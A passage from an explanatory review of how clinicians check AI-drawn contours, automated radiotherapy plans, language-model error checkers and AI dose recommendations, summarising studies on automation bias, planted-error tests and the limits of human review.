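*A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of review in ordinary care. NHS England commissioned the study, which used the records of 626 patients from eight English departments. Software drew the organs at risk for 399 patients, and staff drew them by hand for the other 227.

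The first reviewers scored 396 of the AI contour sets. They judged that 15.9% needed no edits, 64.4% minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. No breast set needed more than minor edits, while prostate and head-and-neck sets needed the most editing.

An oncologist interviewed by Baeza and colleagues gave a more optimistic estimate, that about 75% of the output needed no editing. The two figures may be compatible if the oncologist was thinking of individual contours, because each set contains several organs. If each of five organs independently had a 70% chance of needing no edits, only 17% of sets would need none.

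AI also changed who reviewed the contours. Oncologists had drawn 86% of the manual contours and reviewed all of them. With AI, they did only 38% of the first reviews. Dosimetrists did 43%, therapeutic radiographers 14%, and physicists and advanced practitioners the rest. This frees oncologists, the scarcest staff, and a dosimetrist who sees the software's output all day may know better than an oncologist how it typically draws contours.

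Some departments had a second review, and the second reviewers still wanted edits in 42% of 184 contour sets, including moderate or major edits in 13%. The order of the pathway suggests that the first reviewer had already corrected these sets. If so, the first review left a fair amount uncorrected.

The software made contouring faster, but patients did not start treatment sooner. Contouring took a median of three days by hand, while AI contours were ready the same day. Review then took a median of three days with AI and one day without, and review in both groups ended a median of seven days after the scan. Treatment began after 17 days with AI and 15 without, a difference that was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

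The main reason was that departments booked review sessions in advance at regular intervals, so a contour that was ready early had to wait for the next session. Most departments had not redesigned their pathways after buying the software. The comparison is rough because some manual cases came from earlier years or from departments without AI. It was also measured in days, so it would not show any minutes that staff saved.

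An editing score records what the reviewer thought needed changing. A set of contours that "needed no edits" may have been correct, or the reviewer may have missed an error. The scale also had no option for rejecting a contour and starting again. To measure how well review removes errors, researchers need to know the correct contour, which records of routine care rarely show.

### The Essen bladder experiment

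In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) found a way to establish the right contour without relying on another doctor's opinion. They used scans from patients who received online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer at University Hospital Essen. Each session produced one scan before the plan was adapted and another afterwards. Between the two scans, the bladder had usually filled and the target had changed shape.

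Thirteen physicians had to match the target volume on the later scan to the approved target on the earlier one. They started from a computer-generated draft, as in an adaptive session, but without a patient waiting on the table.

The drafts came from three methods. The outline method deformed the earlier target to follow the contours of the bladder and rectum. The hybrid method used both those contours and image brightness. The copy method lined up the two scans and transferred the target unchanged. AI had drawn the bladder and rectum on the later scan, so its errors could carry over into the target, but no neural network drew the target itself. The experiment therefore tests how physicians correct computer drafts in general, with AI used for part of the drafting.

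#### Ground truth and endpoint

Two researchers who took no part in the corrections screened 213 treatment sessions. They looked for patches of the target's surface, between 1 and 25 cm², where the outline and hybrid drafts were more than 5 mm apart. They kept patches close to a landmark visible on both scans, such as the edge of the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. They then aligned the scans on that landmark and copied the nearby part of the target from the earlier scan to the later one. This gave them the true position of each patch, if the tissue had moved with the landmark.

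The final test had 13 patches from ten treatment sessions. Each physician corrected all ten targets three times over up to three months, starting from a different draft each time. The order was random, and the physicians did not know which patient they were looking at or which method had produced the draft. They had up to 100 minutes for ten cases, so extreme haste is unlikely to explain the results.

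The endpoint was the mean distance between the corrected patch and its true position. The draft that started farther from the truth, whether the outline or the hybrid, also ended up farther away after correction in 151 of 169 comparisons (13 patches times 13 physicians), or 89% (95% confidence interval 84% to 94%). If review had removed the errors, this would have happened only about half the time.

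The physicians noticed that something was wrong. They made the larger adjustment to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they didn't move it far enough. As anchoring would predict, part of the original error remained, 70% on average, so a contour that started 10 mm out would still be 7 mm out after review.

Individual physicians left between 43% and 100% of the error uncorrected. Those with less than two years of contouring experience left about 12 to 13 percentage points more than the others, but physicians with over four years did no better than those with two to four. Combining all the physicians' corrections into a consensus contour helped little and still left 62% of the error, because the drafts had biased most physicians in the same direction.

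Some of this pull toward the draft may be reasonable. A target does not always follow a visible edge, and a physician who can't tell where the boundary lies has little reason to move the drafted contour. But if the draft is wrong, the patient would still be treated according to its error.

The researchers chose patches where the drafts disagreed strongly, so the experiment does not show how often errors of this size occur. On the rest of the target's surface, which gives some idea of more ordinary conditions, the outline and hybrid drafts typically differed by only 1.8 mm, and correction removed a quarter of that difference. The study comes from one hospital. It also can't show whether a draft is worse than no draft, because no physician drew a target from a blank scan.

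#### Effect on dose

Guberina and colleagues also calculated how the remaining errors would affect the treatment. They analysed the strips of true target that the outline draft had left out, because that method did worse on 11 of the 13 patches. For each strip they calculated the equivalent uniform dose, the even dose that would have the same effect as the uneven dose the strip received. Their formula weighted cold spots heavily because a small underdosed area can undermine the treatment.

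| Contour | Safety margin | Strips below 95% of the intended dose |
|---|---|---|
| Draft before correction | 3 mm | 38% |
| Consensus after correction | 3 mm | 23% |
| Consensus after correction | 5 mm | 15% |
| Consensus after correction | 7 mm | 8% |

These percentages correspond to five, three, two and one of the 13 strips, so they are only a rough guide. The strips left after correction were also small, with a median of 1.4% of the target volume.

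Physicians' corrections improved the dose, but a margin of 7 mm was still needed to protect more than 90% of the strips. This matters because the plan is adapted each day to allow a smaller margin and spare the healthy tissue around the bladder. Guberina and colleagues conclude that the margin should include an allowance for errors that reviewers leave behind. The harm over a whole course of treatment would depend on whether those errors fall in the same place each day. Errors in different places partly cancel out, but if the software keeps making the same mistake, the same tissue is underdosed each time.

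### Planted errors in OSAIRIS

Review did better in a test on organs at risk. *OSAIRIS* (Constantinou, Hoole and Wong, 2025) evaluates an open-source network of the same name, which outlines organs in the head and neck and in the male pelvis, as part of its development into a medical device. In a "Mystery Shopping" experiment, the team inserted errors into the network's contours to see whether clinicians would notice and correct them.

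Editing removed 72% of the errors in the head and neck cases and 81% in the prostate cases. Clinicians showed anchoring here too, more for some structures than others. The results are hard to compare with those from Essen, which were measured as millimetres of remaining error. The tasks also differed, because one study contoured organs and the other contoured targets, which usually have less clear edges.

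Whether catching 72% of errors is good enough depends on how often the software makes them. If it makes a serious error in 50 of 1,000 head and neck patients, 14 patients would go on to planning with the error uncorrected. If it makes a serious error in only five of 1,000, one or two would. The real figure could be higher or lower, since planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

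Clinicians also rated contours without knowing who or what had drawn them, and they did not rate the expert reference contours above the AI ones. The network may draw about as well as a specialist, or clinicians may not be very good at telling a better contour from a worse one. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, but the second would be less reassuring, because review depends on clinicians being able to judge contours.

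The network saved an average of 30 minutes per head and neck case and five minutes per prostate case, after editing time was counted. Few departments would give up these savings and go back to drawing every contour by hand, even if reviewers miss a quarter of the errors.

### Better agreement, lower accuracy

*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared editing AI-drawn contours with starting from a blank scan, which the Essen experiment did not do. Two oncologists in Iran, each with more than ten years' experience, contoured prostate patients by hand. Two months later, they edited contours from a commercial AI product for the same patients, without seeing their earlier work. A panel of three specialists drew reference contours together.

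Editing AI drafts made the two oncologists' contours much more similar. For the prostate target, the Dice overlap between them rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But the contours were no closer to the reference, based on Dice scores for 25 patients.

| Structure | AI draft | First oncologist, by hand | First oncologist, edited AI | Second oncologist, by hand | Second oncologist, edited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
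| Prostate target | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Both oncologists improved the AI's prostate contour by editing it, but both had drawn better contours by hand. The edited contours did less well on the distance measure. For the second oncologist, the 95th percentile distance from the reference was 5.4 mm for the contour drawn by hand, 9.7 mm for the unedited AI draft and 11.8 mm for the edited draft. The pattern for the rectum was similar but weaker. For the bladder, where the AI draft was already good, editing it was as good as drawing by hand or better.

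Many studies count closer agreement between doctors as a benefit of AI contouring, and it often is. But two people who correct the same draft will agree partly because they kept the same errors. A department that measures only consistency could conclude that its contours had improved when they had become less accurate.

The study involved only two oncologists and one product. The reference was also drawn by hand, which may have favoured the manual contours. Even so, the results fit the Essen finding that a poor draft of a structure that is hard to contour leads experienced doctors to produce contours different from those they would have drawn themselves.

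### When leaving an error alone is sound judgement

Leaving a small error uncorrected can be a reasonable decision. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that oncologists may have noticed that a draft was slightly off and judged it "good enough". The College's advice to edit only where it affects the plan calls for this kind of judgement. Experts' own contours differ by several millimetres, safety margins absorb some of the error, and an organ far from the tumour receives little dose wherever its edge is drawn.

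In *Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system*, by Chen, Lee and colleagues, oncologists in Taiwan edited AI contours for 50 head and neck patients. They deliberately left some errors alone, taking into account how far the organ was from the high-dose region and how serious a complication would be. For the lower jaw, for example, the AI contour had a Dice overlap with the manual one of only 0.41 before editing and 0.42 after. For each patient, the same oncologist drew the manual contour and edited the AI one.

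Leaving the contour unchanged might have been good judgement, but radiation can damage the jawbone, and Chen and colleagues did not calculate the dose. A deliberate decision to leave the contour and a failure to question it would look the same in their data.

#### Does re-optimising the plan make the errors harmless?

Arjmandi and colleagues calculated doses for nine patients per oncologist. When they made a new plan for each set of contours, all the plans met the hospital's criteria, and most of the dose differences between manual, edited and reference contours disappeared. They take this as a sign that geometric errors often don't matter when the planner can compensate for them.

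The result is weaker than it looks because each new plan appears to have been scored on the same contours used to make it. As with the shortened rectum contour in the adapted plan, the score excludes tissue outside the contour, so a plan can score well and still underdose a strip of prostate that the contour left out. It would be more useful to make the plan from the edited contour and then measure the dose to the reference prostate.

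Their other calculation shows that such scores can mislead, because an error that shrinks the target can improve its dose figures. They applied one fixed plan, made for the reference contours, to the manual and edited contours. In one patient, 95% of the target (including its margin) received at least 62.0 Gy when the manual contour defined the target and 65.1 Gy when the edited AI contour did, although the manual contour was closer to the reference. The edited contours tended to be too small in the middle of the prostate, so a larger share of their volume lay inside the high-dose region.

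The technique also limits how far the study's results apply to modern treatment. The hospital's planning system could not vary the intensity within each beam, so the plans used four simple fields and margins of roughly 5 to 10 mm. Intensity-modulated and stereotactic plans fit the dose more tightly around the target, which leaves less room for contouring errors. The Essen team's calculation is a better guide to these plans because it gives the dose to the tissue that the contour missed.

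Small contouring errors also matter in small organs. *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep-learning autosegmentation*, a study of organs in the brain, found clinically significant dose changes more often in the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, than in the other critical structures.

#### Can experts tell which errors matter?

The case for light editing depends on whether reviewers can predict which contour changes will alter the dose. Kamath, Mercado and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor*, tested this with 54 altered target contours in patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They made treatment plans for the altered contours to find the real effect on dose. A network trained to predict dose estimated this effect more accurately than the clinicians did, and its estimates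 varied less.

In a follow-up survey published in 2025, four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists judged whether such changes would make the dose to organs at risk better, worse or no different. They called 46% of the harmless changes "worse". None identified any change as better, although four were. Agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.33 to 0.74.

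These experts tended to overestimate harm, which is likely to lead to too much editing, so the survey does not suggest that clinicians accept dangerous errors. But experienced staff often disagreed about which errors matter, and a reviewer who leaves an error because "it won't affect the plan" is relying on that same judgement.

*A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* proposes using a predicted dose to direct reviewers to the brain contours that matter most. Reviewers would have a dose estimate while editing, but they would also have to trust another AI output.

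For now, light editing seems easiest to defend for organs clearly far from the target. It is much harder to defend for the target itself, or for an organ next to it, when nobody has calculated how the remaining error affects the dose to the real anatomy.

### Detecting fading attention

Reviewers may become less careful as the software proves reliable. The College describes one version of this as "review fatigue", in which a reviewer who has grown used to a system may not report an error that slowly becomes more common. Re-running the software on old test scans can detect changes in the software but not in how reviewers check its contours.

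#### Tracking edits

The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to compare each AI draft with the contour that staff approved. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic script to do this for 1,255 patients treated over 18 months at Imperial College Healthcare in London. About 40 staff had reviewed the drafts.

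The share of contours that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Part of the rise occurred because the department had changed its practice or the software's settings for two structures, and the manufacturer had improved the software's contouring of another. Without those three structures, the share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Most of the change came after the first two months.

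Staff explained that local practice had become more standardised and that they had stopped correcting areas with no effect on the plan. Mason and colleagues accept that this may be true, but say they can't tell a conscious change of practice from automation bias and suspect both.

The audit was more clearly useful for finding unusual cases. In one two-month period, the software drew only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the department reported the problem to the manufacturer. The script also found contours that a person had edited wrongly. All the outliers the team describes either had been corrected before treatment or had no clinical effect.

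In *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues followed four radiographers in a pilot study of more than 400 patients. The radiographers edited 13 of 14 structures less in routine practice than in the commissioning tests. For the brain, only one of the four still made corrections similar to those at commissioning. A departmental average would not show this difference between individuals.

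After the team showed the radiographers their results, one radiographer began editing the AI outlines much more. Over the next ten days, this radiographer's average surface Dice score fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The score measures how much of the approved outline stays within a set distance of the AI outline. Doolan and colleagues interpreted the change as a reduction in automation bias, but ten days is a short time, and someone who knows that a colleague is counting edits may make unnecessary ones. The study did not show that the new contours were more accurate.

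*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, suggests tracking editing time alongside the overlap between draft and final contours. If overlap rises while editing time falls, and the software has not changed, automation bias may be the cause. However, sensible light editing produces the same two trends.

It would help to record where staff are making fewer edits. If they stop correcting the thigh bones but still correct the rectal wall beside the prostate, they are probably following the College's advice. If corrections decline equally in both places, the department has more reason to worry. Mason and colleagues want to add the effect on dose and results for individual reviewers to their audit, but say their current systems make both difficult.

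#### Seeding known errors

A department can test reviewers' attention more directly by planting errors in the contours, as the OSAIRIS team did. Because the department knows what the errors are, it can count how many each reviewer catches instead of guessing from the number of edits. The College lists deliberately introducing errors as a way to assess bias, and suggests keeping a local collection of bad AI contours for training new reviewers.

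The safest way to test reviewers with planted errors is to use copies of past patients' scans, so that a missed error can't affect anyone's treatment. But reviewers may work more carefully if they know they are being tested. Planting errors in live cases would be more realistic, but the department would need a reliable way to remove every planted error before planning begins.

A small test also gives only a rough estimate of how well one person detects errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A department could use such a test to notice that its reviewers miss many errors in one organ's contours, but not to rank its staff.

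An independent check avoids some of these problems. Occasionally, a clinician could contour a patient without seeing the AI draft, and the department could compare the result with the contour that the usual reviewer approved. This takes up the time that the software was meant to save, so it is realistic only for a sample of patients. But it would also give staff the manual practice that the College wants them to keep up.

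#### Whether people should check everything

Monitoring may become harder as the software improves, because reviewers will see fewer errors and have less reason to expect them. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI-based auto-segmentation algorithm*, found that gross failures in contouring head and neck organs were already extremely rare. They suggest that reviewers may soon be able to stop inspecting every contour by hand if automatic checks are accurate enough.

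Others expect review to continue but take less work. In *Three discipline collaborative radiation therapy (3DCRT) special debate*, Kang and colleagues accept that current guidelines require expert oversight, but argue that this oversight is becoming less of a burden as the models become more accurate.

Both positions are more convincing for gross failures than for the errors in Essen. A simple program can flag a thigh bone contoured outside the body. It would be less likely to catch a bladder target that is smooth, plausible and 7 mm out of place. Most of the Essen physicians corrected less than half of such an error, even though they had both scans in front of them.

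## Approving AI-made treatment plans and dose recommendations

Clinicians approve two kinds of AI output in radiotherapy that call for different kinds of review. A treatment plan sets out how the machine will deliver a dose the oncologist has already prescribed, such as 60 Gy to the prostate in 20 sessions. A dose recommendation addresses what dose to prescribe, such as whether the patient should have 60 Gy or 66 Gy.

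A reviewer can check a plan against limits that the department set beforehand. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set of limits for prostate cancer. (PTV, the planning target volume, is the target plus its safety margin.) At least 98% of the prostate target must receive 57 Gy, and no more than 3% of the rectum and 15% of the bladder may receive 60 Gy. The planning program calculates these figures before treatment starts, so the reviewer can see during the review whether the plan meets the limits.

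Such limits do not determine whether 60 or 66 Gy is the better choice, because a planner may be able to satisfy them at either dose. The reviewer can check that the recommended dose falls within guidelines and that the software used the right patient's data, but cannot tell at the time of review whether it is the better dose. A clinician may therefore be able to review the basis of a recommendation, as FDA's test requires, and still be unable to verify the recommendation.

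A plan that meets every limit may not be the best one available. Jafar and Jia (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy*, argue that clinicians often accept inferior plans unknowingly because nobody knows the best achievable plan for a given patient. They cite an analysis of the RTOG-0126 clinical trial in which 9.1% of patients had plans with a complication risk 10% higher than necessary.

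### What physics review covers

The physician judges whether the plan does what the prescription intended, and the physicist reviews its technical side. *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy*, a 2020 report from a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), proposed 151 items for physicists to check before treatment with X-rays or electrons, according to *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*. These include whether the plan matches the prescription, whether it treats the correct side of the body, and whether the planner has scaled the dose correctly. The AAPM's shorter *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* sets a minimum standard and recommends that several people check the highest-risk items.

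*Quality control quantification*, by Ford and colleagues, worked out what share of a set of recorded incidents each routine check could have detected. Physics plan review could have detected 63%, and every other check less than 50%, but seven checks together could have detected 97%. Firing the beams at a detector before treatment added little, though it takes physicists a lot of time.

These percentages are upper limits. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* puts the effectiveness of a physics check at only 60% "even assuming perfect performance". The remaining errors do not show up in the material the physicist reviews.

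Real reviewers also miss errors they could have seen. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation therapy*, studied incidents at one institution. According to Omar Nusrat's summary in *MedPhysBench* (2026), physics review had missed most of the errors it could have detected. Incident records may make review look worse than it is, because a physicist who spots an error and has it fixed within minutes may not report it.

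Researchers can measure error detection more cleanly by planting errors in plans, as Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) did in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness of the physics plan review*. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*, report that physicists in Gopan's study detected 67% of 113 errors. If physics review can in principle catch 63% of errors, and physicists find about two thirds of those, it stops 42% of all errors. This is a rough estimate from two different sets of errors, but it shows why departments don't rely on one check.

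Nealon and colleagues then ran their own test on automatically generated plans. Eight physicists at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston each reviewed ten plans, five of which contained a serious error, such as treating the wrong side. They found 27 of the 40 errors (68%), almost the same rate as Gopan's. Two weeks later they reviewed ten more plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). Without the checklist, they were least likely to notice a dose scaled too high or too low, but detection of that error rose from 25% to 75% with it.

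Some of that gain may have come from practice, because all the physicists used the checklist in the second round. Most of them found it too long, so the team cut it to 18 items and randomly assigned trainees to work with or without it. Trainees with the short list detected 70% of the errors, compared with 53% for those without it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Checklists probably help, but physicists using them still miss some serious errors.

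A reviewer can notice an error and still fail to act on it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, a radiation therapist reviewing planning scans pointed out every planted error aloud, then became distracted and approved all the scans.

### Correct plans for wrong instructions

Fully automated planning still depends on people for some steps, and their mistakes can pass through the software uncorrected. Court and colleagues studied this with a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software intended mainly for clinics in poorer countries. A user enters the prescribed dose, the parts to treat and the safety margins, and the software draws all the contours and makes the plan.

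The team generated plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong instructions for five. Two had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60. Four, including one of those two, had a uniform 3 mm margin, when the directive called for 4 mm behind the prostate, 6 mm on its other sides and 5 mm around the lymph nodes. Five physicists reviewed the plans as they normally would. They had the directive but not the form used to enter the instructions.

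By the study's count, the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never queried a correct one. They did much worse on margins. Two physicists didn't comment on margins, so they missed every error. The other three flagged all four wrong margins, but cleared only 2, 5 and 10 of the 16 correct ones, respectively. A planner has little reason to look for a mistake when the warning comes from someone who objects to nearly every plan.

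These errors would have affected treatment. Each plan met its dose goals for the target the software had used. When Court and colleagues measured the same plans against the target with the correct margin, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. As with the shortened rectum contour, the dose figures looked acceptable because the software had calculated them for the wrong shape.

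For half the patients, the team put "NonStandardMargin" or "StandardMargin" in the target's name. This did not help, apparently because the physicists didn't expect to find that information there. They also found margins hard to measure by hand in three dimensions, and recreating them in a second program produced small differences that looked like errors.

Court and colleagues now favour preventing the error with default margins and an immediate alert when a user changes them, and they also suggest automatic verification. These measures are untested, and the study had only five reviewers from one hospital. Still, a computer can easily compare an entered margin with a written rule, so it seems wasteful to have a physicist do this with an on-screen ruler.

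### Choosing between the machine's plan and a person's

In 2021, Chris McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto published the best-known comparison of AI and human plans, *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer*. Their software used a random forest, a type of machine learning, trained on the plans of 99 earlier patients. It looked for the patients most similar to the new one and inferred a plan from theirs.

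According to the hospital's own account (UHN, 2021), oncologists compared an AI plan with a human plan for each of 100 patients without knowing which was which. They judged 89% of the AI plans acceptable and preferred the AI plan for 72% of patients. Planning took 47 hours instead of 118.

The oncologists chose the AI plan 83% of the time for patients who had already finished treatment, when the choice was only an exercise. They chose it 61% of the time for patients who were about to start treatment and would receive the chosen plan. Hospital Healthcare Europe reports that the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and that the researchers could not fully explain it.

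The oncologists may have examined the plans more closely when a patient would actually be treated, or given more weight to small flaws that hadn't seemed to matter in a simulation. The groups also contained different patients, although they were similar. Distrust of machines is an unlikely explanation because the oncologists did not know which plan came from the software, though some may have guessed. Whatever the cause, simulations may overstate how often clinicians would choose the AI plan in practice. Even so, the oncologists chose the AI plan for most of the patients who were about to be treated.

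The hospital went on to use AI plans for most of its prostate patients. The team took about six months to build the software and more than two years to make everyone comfortable with it. McIntosh and another leader of the study receive royalties from a company that sells planning software.

Newer planning tools can handle more difficult anatomy and give reviewers more to read, but some of the evidence for them again comes from past patients. Studies of the next two tools showed that they can make good plans on a computer, but did not test whether oncologists would choose those plans for patients awaiting treatment.

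### SAGE and its reasoning logs

SAGE (Secure Agent for Generative Dose Expertise) uses a large language model to operate a planning program. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 41 past patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. Each had received 18 Gy in a single session, so there was no later session in which to correct a mistake.

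SAGE receives a description of the anatomy, the prescription and the current dose figures. It changes the priorities in the optimisation program, waits for the new dose calculation, and tries again until the plan meets every goal, up to ten times. The team compared two language models, QwQ-32B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1-70B, which mostly does not.

Plans from the reasoning model were similar to the hospital's own. A median of 96.8% of the target received the full dose, compared with 96.5% in the human plans. Nusrat and colleagues found no significant difference in the highest dose or in how tightly the dose fitted the target, but they did not set a margin for equivalence in advance, so they can't rule out small differences. The AI plans gave less dose to the right cochlea, part of the inner ear, but not to the left. The researchers have no firm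 explanation for this, and both sets of plans were well below the limit.

Unlike a finished plan, the logs include the model's written account of which limits it was checking, the predicted effect of a change, and the trade-offs it made. If the dose to an organ seems high, the physicist can look for the point at which SAGE tried to lower it and see what happened to the target. The logs also contain the actual settings and dose results, so the physicist can check some of the written account against the numbers. These checks don't establish whether the written reasoning reflects what actually drove the model's choices.

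In the reasoning model's logs, Nusrat and colleagues counted 457 instances of checking a limit in advance, 609 of weighing one goal against another and 1,888 of predicting an effect. The other model's logs had 0, 7 and 58. A script found these instances by searching for words and phrases such as "balance", "instead" and "will result in", and people checked only a 10% sample. A model trained to write at length will use more of these words. The counts show that the logs contain material to review, but they don't show whether the reasoning was sound.

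The logs are also long. The script counted 5,388 instances across all six categories, about 131 per patient. Reading every one would take up some of the time that automation saved, but a physicist who skimmed them could miss something important. The study did not test whether the logs help anyone find a bad plan.

Human review played a small part in the experiment. One physicist accepted plans that met the numerical criteria and returned the rest with the same request, to make the dose fit the target more closely. Both models improved their plans in response. This shows that SAGE can follow an instruction, but a fixed rule could have replaced the physicist in this experiment.

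### Planners stepping in on irregular cases

In a Japanese study, planners intervened to correct specific faults. Tomori, Narazaki and Tasaka (2026), in *AI‐assisted VMAT planning incorporating deep learning‐based dose prediction for head and neck cancer*, made 12 plans for 11 past patients, some with very large tumours. One patient's tumour had ruptured during treatment, changing the shape of the neck. The software predicted a suitable dose distribution and turned it into nested regions, each with its own dose goal for the planning program.

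Nine plans kept the highest dose within the hospital's limit of 115% of the prescription. The other three, including the one for the ruptured tumour, had hotspots of 120% to 124% near the skin. Planners changed the optimisation settings and brought these down to between 109% and 112%. An AI-assisted plan took about 30 minutes, or about 45 to 60 minutes if it needed this correction, compared with about two hours for a manual plan.

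Reviewers can easily find a hotspot above a fixed limit because the program displays the number. Faults in the dose to the parotid glands, which produce saliva, can be harder to find. When the target overlaps these glands, the hospital prioritises protecting the one on the opposite side from the tumour. The AI plans gave that gland an average of 20.2 Gy, against 16.8 Gy in the human plans, and gave less to the gland beside the tumour. An average of 20.2 Gy is still under the hospital's 26 Gy limit, so a reviewer looking only for violations could approve a plan that reversed the hospital's priorities.

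The planners knew from experience what to change, and Tomori and colleagues worry that full automation could erode this skill. The study is small, and its authors received grants from the software's maker.

### Language models as error checkers

If people miss a third of planted errors, a language model might serve as a second checker. MedPhysBench tests this on the hand calculations that physicists use to verify doses and machine settings. Omar Nusrat gave 12 models a colleague's worked calculation, or only its final result, and asked whether it was correct. Half of the calculations contained one planted error.

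Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, and a crude rule that flags unusual results without calculating anything caught 37% of them. Weaker models were much less useful, and Mistral Large 3 flagged 67% of the correct worksheets.

When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a department checks 10,000 calculations and 100 are wrong. A model that catches 99% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of correct results, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it saw only the result, would raise 99 true alarms and 396 false ones. Only one alarm in five would point to a real error. Physicists who kept finding nothing wrong might start to dismiss the alarms.

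Omar Nusrat also tested one mistake in more depth. A beam weakens with the square of the distance from its source, so a dose calculation must correct for any difference between the machine's calibration distance and the distance to the patient. In the test cases, leaving out this correction would overdose the patient by 3% to 6.5%. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left it out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out of all 20 of its own calculations, accepted all 20 wrong results and flagged 19 of 20 correct ones.

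A checker that shares a misconception with the person it checks will miss the resulting error, however carefully it recalculates. The three strongest models in this part of the test caught the missing correction in every worksheet. But when Claude Opus 5.5 saw only the final result, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong answers, even though it had made the correction every time in its own work.

MedPhysBench gives models every input, and they do not have to check whether it is right. It therefore does not cover the situation that gave Court's physicists trouble, in which the software had calculated correctly from a wrong margin. It also does not test whole plans, and no physicists have yet taken it for comparison. The best models look useful as an extra check on arithmetic, but there is no evidence yet that they can replace a physicist's review of a plan.

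### How ARCliDS recommends a dose

The tools described so far all start from a prescription, but ARCliDS (Adaptive Radiotherapy Clinical Decision Support) recommends a change to the dose itself, partway through treatment. Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023) described it in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*. It has two versions, one for a common type of lung cancer and one for cancer that starts in the liver.

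The lung version of ARCliDS assumes 30 sessions. After 20, the clinician looks at how the tumour and the patient have responded and chooses the dose per session for the last ten. Liver patients receive three high-dose sessions, wait a month, and may then have two more. ARCliDS uses 13 pieces of information about each patient, such as tumour size, proteins in the blood and, in lung cancer, certain genes.

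Its predictions concern two quantities:

- **Tumour control probability (TCP)** is the estimated chance that the treatment will keep the tumour from growing back where the beam was aimed.
- **Normal tissue complication probability (NTCP)** is the estimated chance of a particular kind of radiation damage. For the lung version this is pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung, that is at least moderately severe. For the liver version it is a defined worsening of liver function.

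The probabilities of tumour control (TCP) and of a normal-tissue complication (NTCP) both rise with dose, so no dose gives both the highest TCP and the lowest NTCP. ARCliDS combines them into a score, TCP × (1 − NTCP), which would be the chance of tumour control without the complication if the two were independent. It adds bonus points for reaching set targets and recommends the dose with the highest total.

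Suppose that 2.0 Gy per session gives a patient a TCP of 60% and an NTCP of 10%, while 2.6 Gy gives 68% and 20%. The basic scores are nearly equal, at 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.540 and 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.544. A patient who already struggles to breathe might reasonably prefer the lower dose, while another might accept the added risk for a better chance of control. The formula cannot represent this difference in preference.

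The predictions rest on little data, with full information available for only 67 lung patients and 71 liver patients. The team therefore generated 10,000 artificial patients to train the part of the system that chooses the dose. On patients held back from training, the prediction model scored between 0.68 and 0.79 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

ARCliDS's developers acknowledge that nobody knows the optimal dose for these patients, so they judged its recommendations by the outcome of the dose each patient received. If the tumour came back and there was no complication, they counted a higher recommended dose as good. By this standard, ARCliDS improved on 74% of the bad decisions in lung cancer and 30% in liver cancer. "Improved" means only that the recommendation changed the dose in the direction they counted as good. No patient received the recommended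 dose, so it is unknown whether it would have worked or whether the change was far too large.

### Doses before and after seeing the recommendation

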